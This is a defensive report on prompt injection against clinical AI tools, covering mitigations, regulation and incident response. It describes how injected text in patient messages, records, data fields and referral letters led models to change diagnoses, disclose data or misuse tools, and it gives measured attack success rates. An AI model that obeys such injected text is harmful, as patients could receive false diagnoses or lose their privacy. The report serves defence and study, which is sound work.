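One of the paper's ten case studies is a medical chatbot that acts as an intermediary between a patient and a doctor. The model summarizes the patient's symptoms and searches a trusted database for an answer. If it finds nothing suitable, it asks the doctor, then explains the doctor's diagnosis to the patient in plain language. Something in the patient's message could change this explanation, making the service appear to give advice that the doctor never gave.

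The basic remedy is to delete the patient's message before the model sees the doctor's answer, but the model's own summary of the symptoms remains and may contain injected text. The software can delete the summary too, but then the model's explanation cannot respond to anything the patient said. A better compromise may be to restrict the summary to fixed fields with no free text, such as a symptom chosen from a list and a duration in days. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that the summary then cannot contain an injection, and that the chatbot keeps most of its usefulness if symptoms fit a rigid format.

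That conclusion holds for instructions but not for false values. If injected text makes the model record "no" in the field for chest pain, the entry is valid but clinically wrong. Many symptoms also fit badly into fields, and an unusual detail that has no field is lost even without an attack. A free-text box would preserve the detail but could again let injected instructions reach later models, so it is probably safest to show that text only to the clinician.

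The paper argues from the structure of each design and does not measure attack success.

### A report generator rebuilt with these controls

Kearns did measure it, for the application that writes medical reports from consultation records. In the original version, a single agent had every tool and all the data. The application assembled its prompt from copies held on the user's computer, which a logged-in user could alter before they reached the server. All requests also shared one conversation, so an injection in one user's request could retrieve another patient's report.

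The redesigned system built the prompt on the server and divided the work among four agents. One decided which agents and tools a report needed, without seeing patient data. Another found the patient's details, a third compared X-rays, and a fourth wrote the report. Each agent handled a single call and kept no conversation history, and the software blocked any tool not on that agent's list. Kearns also added a detector for injected text and a check on each agent's tool use.

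In May and June 2026, Kearns ran 500 attack trials, using 60 scenarios and five small commercial models. Kearns tested the original version on all 60 scenarios and the redesign on 40. The other 20 used a route that the redesign removed by building the prompt on the server. Those 20 had succeeded in 59% of trials on the original. Kearns counts the route as closed by design and did not retest it.

| Attack | Original | Redesign |
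|---|---|---|
| Through retrieved records | 31% | 10% |
| Through free-text data fields | 42% | 25% |
| Any goal outside the report task, such as disclosing data or misusing tools | 21.7% | 2.5% |
| Changing the diagnosis through retrieved records | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Changing the diagnosis through data fields | 76.7% | 73.3% |

The last three rows regroup the same trials by the attacker's goal. Kearns chose this grouping after seeing the results, so this breakdown is exploratory. No attack on the redesign disclosed a patient's record or caused unintended tool use, but attempts to change the diagnosis through a data field still succeeded in 22 of 30 trials, down from 23 before the redesign.

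Kearns suggests that retrieved records did less damage than the free-text fields because they reached the report-writing agent only through another agent's structured output, while the fields reached it directly. This explanation would support using fixed formats, but Kearns did not log how the agents handled retrieved text, so could not confirm it.

The redesign also raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5% to 86.5%, perhaps because each agent had a simpler job. Median time per report rose by 5 to 72 seconds, depending on the model and the type of report. Four of the five models cost at most 20% more per report, and the fifth cost up to 51% more.

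The improvement was large partly because the original was so insecure, and software that already builds its prompts on the server would probably gain less. Kearns wrote and scored the attacks alone, knowing which version each result came from, and ran each scenario once per model. None of the attackers adapted to the finished defences. No attack succeeded in the 25 tool misuse trials, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of about 13%.

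Kearns proposes, but has not tested, a further control for the diagnosis. In this application, a separate image classifier estimates the probability of Covid-19 from the X-ray. Ordinary software could add that estimate to the report after the language model has finished, then flag any sentence that contradicts it. This control would suit laboratory results and other values from a trusted source, but not a referral letter's opinion about the cause of a patient's pain, because there is no trusted value to check it against.

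### Fixed rules, source labels and logs

A fixed rule is ordinary software that acts when a set condition is met, regardless of what the model writes. In triage, a rule could immediately send a nurse every message that mentions chest pain or trouble breathing. The rule has to search the patient's original words, because a search of the model's summary would miss anything the model left out. It should only be able to raise urgency, so that no text in a message can trigger it to move the patient down the queue.

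Such rules are crude. A search for "chest pain" flags "no chest pain" but misses "an elephant sitting on me". Broader rules catch more emergencies but send nurses more harmless messages, and a patient who wants to be seen sooner can trigger a rule just by mentioning the right symptom.

For allergies, the rule compares each proposed prescription with the structured allergy list and blocks any that conflict until a clinician or pharmacist decides whether to proceed. This would have interrupted many of the unsafe prescriptions in the simulated clinic, where agents often ignored allergies when asked. The rule fails if the allergy appears only in an outside letter or if the model can edit the list.

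Source labels show where each passage came from. Khozam wants AI-generated entries to carry labels recording what produced them, when, and from which sources. In a summary, each statement would link to the letter or note behind it, as in Duke's Scout tool. A clinician could then see when a surprising diagnosis rests on one outside letter. But labels only help with what the summary includes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make this point about product reviews, where citations can support a recommendation without showing why the other products were left out. Labels also take time to check, and they protect later readers only if they remain attached when someone signs or copies the note.

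With logs, a hospital can trace a bad output to the text that caused it and find the other outputs that a harmful document affected. The logs need to include the exact input, the model version, the output, any attempted actions and the places where staff saved the result. In Kearns' study, the redesigned system stopped 43 attacks that had worked on the original. From the logs, Kearns could attribute six of these blocks to the tool lists and at most six more to the detector. Kearns could not say which control had stopped the other 31, partly because the system did not log the final check's decisions.

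The tool-list log also held evidence of failed attacks, because in those six trials the model had tried to make the forbidden call. A hospital that reviewed such entries could find the document responsible before it reached a less protected tool. But detailed logs are a second copy of the medical record and need the same protection as the original.

### How often clinicians correct AI drafts

Most of these designs still rely on a person to notice clinical errors. Clinicians do edit AI-drafted notes, often substantially. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, an analysis of 200 encounters, the most common edits concerned orders (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%). Only 7.2% concerned language style. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that some clinicians use only the sections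 of a draft they consider reliable.

Physicians vary widely in how much they edit AI-drafted notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. Among the 960 notes with editing data, the median note had 9.0% of its words changed, and 14.9% had no edits. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians.

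A physician may leave a note unedited because it is good. The physicians rated 356 drafts and found nothing wrong with about two-thirds of them. But 18% left out something the physician would have included, and 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if uncorrected. These physicians had been at the visits and usually rated the drafts the same day, but a clinician who reads a summary of another hospital's records has no memory of the care to compare it with.

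*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York City, who used 19.4% of the replies drafted for patient portal messages. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that went unanswered, so staff had extra text to look through for no benefit. Clinicians who ignore a draft avoid its errors, but the hospital has then paid for a tool that adds to their reading.

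Careful review can use up the time that the tool was meant to save. In simulations covered by *For the record*, clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note, which would come to 90 minutes for 20 patients. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 portal conversations. The researchers concluded that editing AI replies may take physicians longer than writing their own. Hospitals that expect large time savings may therefore be assuming, without realising it, that clinicians will review the output only lightly.

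Physicians can also adopt a model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors inserted. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, yet those who received the flawed suggestions reasoned significantly worse, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial closely resembles a successful injection because the researchers deliberately corrupted the advice without the physicians' knowledge.

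Experience partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and wrong unusually often, so these rates don't apply directly to practice. The review describes it as plausible that fluent text makes people more trusting, but found no study that tested this directly.

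### Why a fluent omission is hard to catch

Omissions are harder for a reviewer to catch than false statements. If a summary wrongly lists diabetes, a clinician can ask the patient or look for a blood test. But if it leaves out a kidney disease, the remaining sentences may all be true and read smoothly, so the clinician can find the omission only by already knowing about the disease or by reading the source. In the experiment by Hauke and colleagues, physicians who saw only the altered summaries flagged almost none of them.

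Using another model as the reviewer does not solve this. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and asked models to score them against the consultation transcript. The models scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the task setup, when the error was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where 50% is chance. Changing the wording, taking votes among repeated answers and automatically optimising the prompt did not produce a usable detector.

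Detection of omissions improved when a model first listed the important facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, instead of being asked whether anything was missing. One version caught 24.6% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both performed poorly when the missing fact was still mentioned elsewhere in the note, for example when a finding was missing from the examination section but the conclusion referred to it.

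Human reviewers may catch omissions about as often as other errors, but they are not good at catching either. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' portal messages. Physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. Reviewers may do worse with a summary drawn from several hundred pages, because a portal message is short and easy to read beside the reply.

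A reviewer could use the method that worked for the models by starting from the source with a short list of information that must be kept, such as allergies, current medicines and urgent symptoms. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study of 565 notes from three commercial scribes, found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. Allergies and medicines are a sensible place to begin because missing or wrong information about them made up the largest group of failures.

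### The NHS false diagnosis

A case in London shows that review can fail even after the reviewer spots the error. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening although he did not have diabetes. At a routine blood test the day after the invitation arrived, he and a nurse looked through his record and found a summary by Annie, an AI tool made by Anima Health.

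The patient had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis around the time of the entry. The summary instead described chest pain and shortness of breath, probable angina from coronary artery disease, and type 2 diabetes, and listed medicines and doses. It gave the source as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City".

The case involved no attack. The NHS representative, Matthew Noble, called it a one-off human error. A staff member who reviewed summaries noticed the mistake and began to correct it, but got distracted and saved the original version. Noble said a person must review every document before the practice acts on or files it. Anima Health did not respond to Nolan's questions.

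The false diagnosis entered the record despite the required review, and apparently triggered the invitation. Better software could have made this less likely, for instance by blocking the filing of a draft while someone had unsaved corrections to it. A fixed rule that compared the sender's address with a directory of real hospitals would have flagged this summary without any medical knowledge. But an injected summary could be much more plausible, with a real hospital's name and a diagnosis that suited the patient's age.

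The man discovered the error because it produced a letter he could recognise as wrong. If the summary had left out a real diagnosis of diabetes, he would have received no letter and might not have noticed the omission for years.

### A referral letter from arrival to billing

Suppose a family doctor refers a patient who gets chest pain when climbing stairs and is allergic to penicillin. Before the referral letter reaches the hospital, a passage is added that leads models to treat the pain as harmless. The hospital uses models to summarize the letter, rank the referral and later suggest billing codes. No study has tested this whole sequence.

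When the letter arrives, the software stores the original and labels its text as coming from outside. The model that reads it can open only this patient's record and has no tools, so the passage cannot make it send data or change an appointment. If someone pastes the letter into a hospital note without the label, later models may treat the passage as the hospital's opinion. The stored original is then the only reliable way to trace the passage.

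The summary has required fields for the main symptom, allergies and medicines, and each entry must quote the letter. Ordinary software can confirm that the quotation appears there, which stops the model from inventing a symptom. This check cannot detect that the model has quoted a mild backache and left out the chest pain. A reviewer may notice the omission by reading the letter, but almost certainly won't from the summary alone.

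If the model gives a referral low priority in triage, a fixed rule can still search the original letter, find "chest pain" and send the referral to a nurse. But if the family doctor wrote "tightness on exertion" and the rule doesn't include that phrase, the referral stays low on the list. The hospital then needs a deadline by which a clinician must read every referral, however low its rank. Without one, the patient waits until the pain gets worse or the family doctor calls.

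At the appointment, the specialist can take a fresh history, which is the best check in the sequence because it doesn't depend on the letter. The allergy is still a risk if the summary left it out and nobody entered it on the structured list, because the prescribing software then has nothing to compare with an order for penicillin. In that case, the specialist or pharmacist has to ask the patient about allergies.

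For medical coding, the model should read the specialist's signed note, not the letter, and software should reject any diagnosis that the note does not support. This works if the specialist wrote the note from the consultation. If an AI tool drafted the note partly from the faulty summary, the specialist may have signed a note containing the wrong diagnosis, and the coder will then find that the note supports it. An auditor could still trace the diagnosis to the letter through the source labels and logs.

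Whether each check uses the original letter or the patient as a source matters more than the number of checks. Suppose three people would each catch a third of omissions by comparing the summary with the letter. If all three do this independently, they miss about 30% of omissions. If only one does and the other two read only the summary, they miss about 67%.

### Testing before release

Goh and colleagues propose checks that a hospital should complete before using a model clinically. Security staff verify where the model came from and test it for hidden triggers, while a clinical committee evaluates its reasoning on local cases, such as triage descriptions typical of the department. The hospital then starts with a narrow function and, before allowing wider use, reviews the data the model reads, the actions it may take and the ways it could fail.

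Those tests need realistic documents and a place where mistakes cannot reach a patient. The portal-message system that Gleason describes, for example, ran on 6,941 real messages inside the institution's firewall, separate from the live record. Each message took about five seconds to process and cost at most about 4.4 cents. The system's software for removing personal details missed some of them, so the team continued to treat every message as confidential.

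Gleason's team tested whether the system worked but did not test whether it could resist an attack. A hospital could use a similar environment for an authorised red-team test, with altered documents arriving by the same routes as real ones. The test should cover the whole workflow, including the reviewers. It should also include documents with honest errors and ordinary instructions to other clinicians, which will be far more common than attacks.

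### Monitoring in use

A supplier may change the model after release, and reviewers may grow less careful as they get used to it. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the shares of notes that clinicians edit heavily or leave untouched. A rise in untouched notes could mean better drafts or weaker review, so the hospital would have to compare a sample of notes with the recordings or source documents. For triage, the sample must include patients the model ranked as low priority. Rerunning a fixed set of test documents after every update would show whether the model itself had changed.

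Automated checks for omissions could help choose which notes to examine. If 18% of 1,000 notes had an omission, as in the Davis pilot, the more sensitive method from Fox and colleagues would flag about 66 of those 180 notes, miss about 114, and wrongly flag about 51 others. More than half of its flags would be correct, because omissions are likely much more common than injections. These numbers are only illustrative, since Fox and colleagues found that the alarm thresholds from their benchmark did not carry over to real commercial notes.

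### Responding to a suspected case

Whether a strange summary comes from an injection or an ordinary model error, the patient's safety comes first, and the hospital can investigate the cause afterwards. A reasonable sequence, though not one that any study has tested, would be:

1. Correct the patient's care, and save the original document, the model's exact input and its output before anyone edits them.
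2. Stop the tool from processing that kind of document, and have staff read those documents themselves.
3. Search the logs for every output that used the same document or others from the same source, and for notes into which staff copied those outputs.
4. Have clinicians review the affected patients against the original documents, starting with those whom the model ranked as less urgent.
5. Correct the records, and tell the patients and any outside clinicians who received the wrong information.
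6. Run the model several times with and without the suspicious passage, in a test environment, to see whether the passage caused the error.

The hospital should be cautious about accusing anyone, because the sender may have copied the passage in good faith or never seen it. It should also keep the tool switched off for those documents until it has fixed the weakness and repeated the test. If the logs don't record which outputs used the document, staff will have to manually check every record the tool could have affected.

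## What medical software rules require

The main medical software laws in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom can cover prompt injection through general duties to manage risk, test security and report harm, but they do not mention it by name. Most of these duties apply only to medical devices. Whether software is a device depends on what its maker intends it to do, so the same model can be subject to strict rules in one product and almost none in another.

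### When software is a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016 Congress removed some software for health professionals from the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets this exemption, which has four conditions:

1. The software does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
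2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as symptoms, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without directing them.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The exemption is binding law, but the FDA's interpretation of it is guidance, so makers may take another approach that satisfies the law. The FDA issued the current version as final guidance in January 2026.

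A tool that summarizes records for clinicians can meet all four conditions. The FDA's examples of exempt software include a tool that helps a professional assemble discharge papers. The FDA also does not intend to enforce device rules against software that summarizes a radiologist's written findings and recommends a specific diagnosis, provided that only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate and a professional reviews and finalizes the text. If the software also analyzes the scan, it is a device under full oversight.

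Whether triage software is regulated depends largely on urgency. Software that sorts patients with chronic back pain into surgical referral or conservative care is not subject to enforcement if a professional reviews the result. Software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury is a device, because a professional may not have time to check how it reached the result. A tool that ranks portal messages is hard to treat as exempt, since its purpose is to find the urgent ones.

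Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers is also a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some of these tools. Billing software is not a device, because another part of the same law excludes administrative software. An injection that inflates a bill with a false diagnosis therefore falls under payment law and contracts, even if the diagnosis stays in the patient's record.

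The European Union's Medical Device Regulation has no exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. Software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating individual patients. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa or higher, and an independent body must assess it before sale. The European Commission proposed changes to the software rule in December 2025, so makers should check the current classes.

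Great Britain's medical device regulations derive from older EU law, which lets makers put much of their software in the lowest class and assess it themselves. NHS England's April 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, since revised, treated plain transcription as unlikely to be a device but summarization by generative AI as likely to be one.

The table applies these rules to four typical tools. The entries are inferences, and a regulator could decide differently about a particular product.

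| Tool | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record summary for a clinician, with no urgent decision | Probably not a device | Probably a device if it informs diagnosis or treatment | Probably a device if generative AI writes it for clinical use |
| Emergency triage for a nurse | Device | Device | Device |
| Symptom checker for patients | Device, with enforcement depending on risk | Device | Device |
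| Billing codes from a finished note | Not a device | Not a device if billing is the only purpose | Not a device if billing is the only purpose |

### The weak point in the American exemption

An injection does not change a tool's legal status, because the conditions depend on what the maker intended. But the fourth condition assumes that a clinician can check the tool's recommendations, and experiments found this safeguard weakest against omissions.

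The FDA's guidance recognizes part of this problem. It discusses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which includes failing to act because the software did not suggest doing so. It also recommends that software tell the professional about missing, corrupted or unexpected input. A summary that labelled text from outside the hospital and listed the documents the software had not processed would fit this advice. But the guidance does not mention prompt injection or cybersecurity, and the maker of a tool that meets the exemption has no device security duties.

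The law lets the health secretary return a type of software to device regulation, after notice and public comment, by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. Simulated attacks alone might not persuade a secretary to do this, and the lack of confirmed cases would make the finding harder to justify.

### What American law requires of a connected device

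A maker that needs FDA authorization for a device able to connect to the internet has binding security duties under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. These have applied since March 2023. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the maker must submit or maintain:

- a plan to find and address vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for disclosing those that outsiders report
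- processes that give reasonable assurance of security, with regular patches and faster ones for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks
- a software bill of materials, which is a list of the software components in the device

The first duty addresses the kind of problem Mindgard described when Doctronic's support system closed its tickets, but it would help only with products that section 524B covers. Some low-risk devices need no authorization, so their makers never make the submission that triggers these duties.

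Device makers must also follow the FDA's quality management regulation, which requires them to manage risk and validate software. A new version, which took effect on February 2, 2026, incorporates the international standard ISO 13485. The FDA reissued its cybersecurity guidance that week to match the new version (Al-Faruque, 2026, *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*). The guidance is not binding, but Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advises companies to check their practices against it.

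The FDA recommends that makers submit a threat model, which sets out how someone could attack the device and the systems around it. It also recommends a risk assessment, diagrams of how data enters and leaves, and test results. The tests should cover misuse and unexpected inputs. For penetration tests, in which testers try to break in, the report should state the testers' expertise and independence, and the tests' scope, duration, methods and results.

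The main text of the guidance does not mention prompt injection, but its security objectives explicitly apply to devices that contain AI. The maker of a referral triage device could hardly produce a complete threat model without considering the text of the referral letters. In a convincing test, the maker would send altered letters through the same route as real ones and report how often the urgency level changed.

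The FDA tells device makers to judge a vulnerability by how easily someone could exploit it, because past incidents cannot show how likely an attack is. A maker following this guidance could not dismiss a prompt injection weakness just because no hospital has reported an attack.

### Where the security guidance fits poorly

The FDA recommends checking that data from outside has the expected format and, where appropriate, falls within safe limits. It also recommends checking that nobody has altered the data in transit, but warns that such checks do not establish that the data is valid. These controls would stop tampering, but not a persuasive injection written by the sender of a referral letter.

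Prompt injection is also difficult to patch. The guidance suggests measuring the share of known vulnerabilities that a maker has fixed and how long the fixes took. These measures make sense for faulty code, but David C expects prompt injection to remain a weakness of current models. A hospital could use a bill of materials to find out which model a device contains, but not how easily injected text can change that model's output.

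The guidance acknowledges that no device can be completely secure. It tells makers to treat a vulnerability they have only partly fixed as a foreseeable risk and to consider further controls. A maker can also transfer some of the risk to users, but only after explaining it and considering whether users can manage it. A warning to "review all outputs" would be a poor way to transfer risk if the reviewer had no time to open the source documents.

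The guidance may also require too little security documentation when a maker replaces one language model with another. Under the guidance, a change to an algorithm is considered unlikely to affect security if it leaves the software's structure and connections alone, and the maker can submit much less security documentation for it. Attack success rates in the simulated clinic differed widely between models in the same software, yet replacing the model might seem to qualify as such a change. The FDA says it will still consider known security concerns whatever the change, so a reviewer could ask for new tests. Makers would have a clearer duty if the guidance stated that a new model requires new tests.

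The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists data poisoning, data leakage and model evasion among the threats to consider. Model evasion, which means altering an input so that a model misclassifies it, is the closest of the three to prompt injection.

### Patient data under HIPAA

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies whether or not a tool counts as a medical device. It covers most healthcare providers, insurers, and the companies that handle electronic patient information for them. They must analyze risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of this information, and take reasonable measures against them. A hospital should therefore be able to show a risk analysis that covers its summarization and coding tools, and records of which people and systems can access patient data.

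HIPAA complements device law, because the FDA generally does not consider a loss of confidential health information to be a direct effect on a device's safety. HIPAA clearly applies when an injection makes a scribe send out a patient's record. It is less clear whether HIPAA applies when an injection puts a false diagnosis in the record. HIPAA protects information from improper alteration, but a note that a clinician has signed is an authorized change, even if injected text shaped it.

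HIPAA usually does not cover a chatbot that a consumer uses independently of any provider or insurer. Patients may give such a service the same information they would give a hospital, with fewer legal protections.

### The European Union's two sets of duties

The Medical Device Regulation requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in risk management and information security, and to protect it against unauthorized access. These requirements are broad enough to include prompt injection, but they do not specify a test for it. Makers must include their risk analysis and test results in the technical documentation.

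Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is more specific, requiring high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to "alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting the systems' vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, makers must take measures against several kinds of attack, including inputs designed to make the model err. Article 15 does not name prompt injection, but this description covers it. It also covers persuasive injection, because the input does not have to contain an order. It probably does not cover a wrong guideline that a patient copied in good faith, since nobody designed it to cause a mistake.

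These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them, partly because the technical standards that makers need were late. The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I. These are delays of 16 and 12 months, according to the explanatory page *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

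Medical devices that need an outside assessment fall under Annex I, so their makers have until August 2028 to comply. But Annex III separately lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, with a deadline of December 2027. A triage tool could fall under both annexes, so its maker would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

The amendment also narrows the Act's definition of a "safety component" of a regulated product, which is one route to high-risk status. The term now covers only AI that its maker intends for preventing or reducing risks to people or property. AI that only assists users, automates work or improves efficiency does not qualify. A coding assistant inside a larger medical product would probably fall outside the definition, and a summary feature might too. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* adds that a product does not need an outside assessment just because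 it contains high-risk AI, if the law governing the product lets the maker assess it against agreed standards.

The European Commission can also limit some AI Act duties where product law protects people equally well. This could spare device makers from documenting the same test twice. Limiting Article 15 would be hard to justify, however, because the Medical Device Regulation's general reference to information security is much less specific than Article 15 about attacks on AI.

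Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, hospitals themselves must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum may be too short to trace an injected passage that sits in a record for years.

### British device rules and NHS standards

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the medical device regulations. These regulations require safe design and risk management in general terms, so a manufacturer would have to infer a duty to test for prompt injection. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

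The NHS in England has two clinical safety standards that apply to health software more widely. DCB0129 covers the maker and DCB0160 covers the organization that deploys the software. Both parties must appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. These standards predate today's language models, but the hazard log suits this problem well because it can include "text in a referral letter changes the urgency level" without anyone having to decide whether the text was an attack, a false belief or stray formatting.

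NHS England also runs a registry of ambient scribe suppliers. According to Khozam, suppliers certify their own compliance, and he argues that the registry could be used to enforce better standards. The NHS's older data security toolkit mainly concerns whether an organization kept its data safe. Since September 2024 the NHS has been moving to the government's Cyber Assessment Framework, which concerns whether systems can withstand attack. The framework's fourth version has begun to include AI risks, but Khozam finds that neither scheme yet addresses whether text in a record influenced a model's output.

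The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, names indirect prompt injection as one of the risks that distinguish AI from other software. It calls for developers to assess threats and test their systems before release. No other official text addresses the subject as directly, but the code is voluntary and has less legal force than the others.

The table shows the status of each text and how closely its wording fits prompt injection.

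| Text | Status | Relevant wording |
|---|---|---|
| US section 524B | Binding | General: security vulnerabilities |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance | Not binding | General: misuse and unexpected inputs |
| FDA decision support guidance | Not binding | Leaves out security, but mentions corrupted or unexpected input |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices (January 2025) | Draft, not binding | General: model evasion |
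| HIPAA Security Rule | Binding | General: integrity and confidentiality of patient data |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Binding | General: information security |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding, from December 2027 or August 2028 | General: inputs designed to make a model err |
| UK device regulations | Binding | General: safe design and risk management |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | Required in the NHS in England | General: clinical hazards |
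| UK AI cyber security code | Voluntary | Names indirect prompt injection |

### Who must report an incident

Reporting duties depend on the kind of harm and on whether the tool is a device.

| Event | Who reports | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Death or serious injury linked to a device, US | The maker, to the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| Death linked to a device, US | The hospital, to the FDA and the maker | 10 working days |
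| Serious injury linked to a device, US | The hospital, to the maker | 10 working days |
| Serious device incident, EU and Great Britain | The maker, to the national regulator | 15 days, or sooner for deaths and public health threats |
| Breach of patient data, US | The provider or insurer, to patients and the health department | 60 days, with a yearly report to the department for breaches affecting fewer than 500 people |
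| Breach of personal data, EU and UK | The organization that controls the data, to the data protection authority | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely |

These duties may not cover a summary that gives a false diagnosis. An American hospital may have nothing to report under device law or HIPAA if its summary tool isn't a medical device and no data leaves the hospital. A European hospital has a somewhat wider duty, because EU and UK data protection law treats the unlawful or accidental alteration of personal data as a breach if a security failure caused it. The hospital would first have to recognize that injected text had caused the error.

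A near miss can be reportable too. European device law covers incidents that might have led to serious harm, and American device makers must report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. But if a nurse corrects a faulty summary without reporting it, the maker may never find out. American doctors' offices, unlike hospitals, have no duty to report device injuries.

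The FDA distinguishes patches for uncontrolled risks from routine patches, which it does not regard as reducing a risk to health. A maker that classed an injection weakness as a controlled risk could probably treat the fix as routine and not file the report that a safety correction requires. This keeps reports of minor updates from overwhelming the FDA, but official records would undercount the weaknesses makers have found.

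### Whether the existing duties are enough

The FDA's approach implies that existing duties can cover AI. In its cybersecurity guidance, the agency applies the same objectives to AI as to other software and asks device makers to update their threat models as new attacks appear. A rule that named today's injection methods could quickly become outdated. A general duty to test for foreseeable misuse already covers those methods, and a device maker would now find it difficult to argue that prompt injection was unforeseeable.

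Some American critics think that device regulation already reaches too far. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that these critics, including the current chair of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support held back useful software by adding conditions that the law arguably didn't contain. Their complaint was about which tools count as devices, not about security. Still, it is a serious objection to closing the gap by making every summary tool a device, since a small supplier might then drop a helpful product.

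Khozam knew of no health system that had published assurance standards treating prompt injection through the patient record as a routine clinical risk, and sees this as a gap. Khozam regards the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk framework as significant progress, but thinks neither fully covers how these risks arise in clinical work.

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, 2026) combines 41 security studies with a review of FDA guidance and privacy law, and finds that regulators rarely require tests of how AI withstands deliberate manipulation. The paper is about corrupted training data, so it is only indirect evidence about prompt injection, but one of its hypothetical scenarios starts with patient-supplied speech. In it, a coordinated group attends appointments with scripted histories, an AI scribe records them, and the false records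 later help train other clinical models. Abtahi gives this scenario a low confidence rating and knows of no precedent.

The paper also argues that privacy laws may hinder detection by restricting comparisons across patients and hospitals. The same false passage could reach several hospitals, and each would see only one odd letter. This concern is reasonable for sharing records between institutions, but it is a less persuasive explanation for poor monitoring within one hospital, because HIPAA calls for organizations to review activity in their own systems.

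The argument that the rules leave a gap is strongest for tools outside device law and for persuasive injection, in which the inserted text gives a false clinical opinion rather than an order. The maker of a triage device must already assess threats and report serious harm, but the maker of an American summary tool may have no such duties, although the tool's errors can reach the same patient. Even a device maker could follow most of the FDA's security advice while testing only for injected orders, because none of that advice includes a test with a false clinical opinion.

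Hospitals can ask for this evidence before any law changes. A purchase contract can require the supplier to provide a penetration test report, test results for both injected orders and false clinical opinions, and new results whenever it replaces the model. The contract can also set a deadline for the supplier to tell the hospital about a weakness, whether or not the tool is a medical device. Large health systems can more easily insist on these terms than small practices, which may have to accept a supplier's standard contract.
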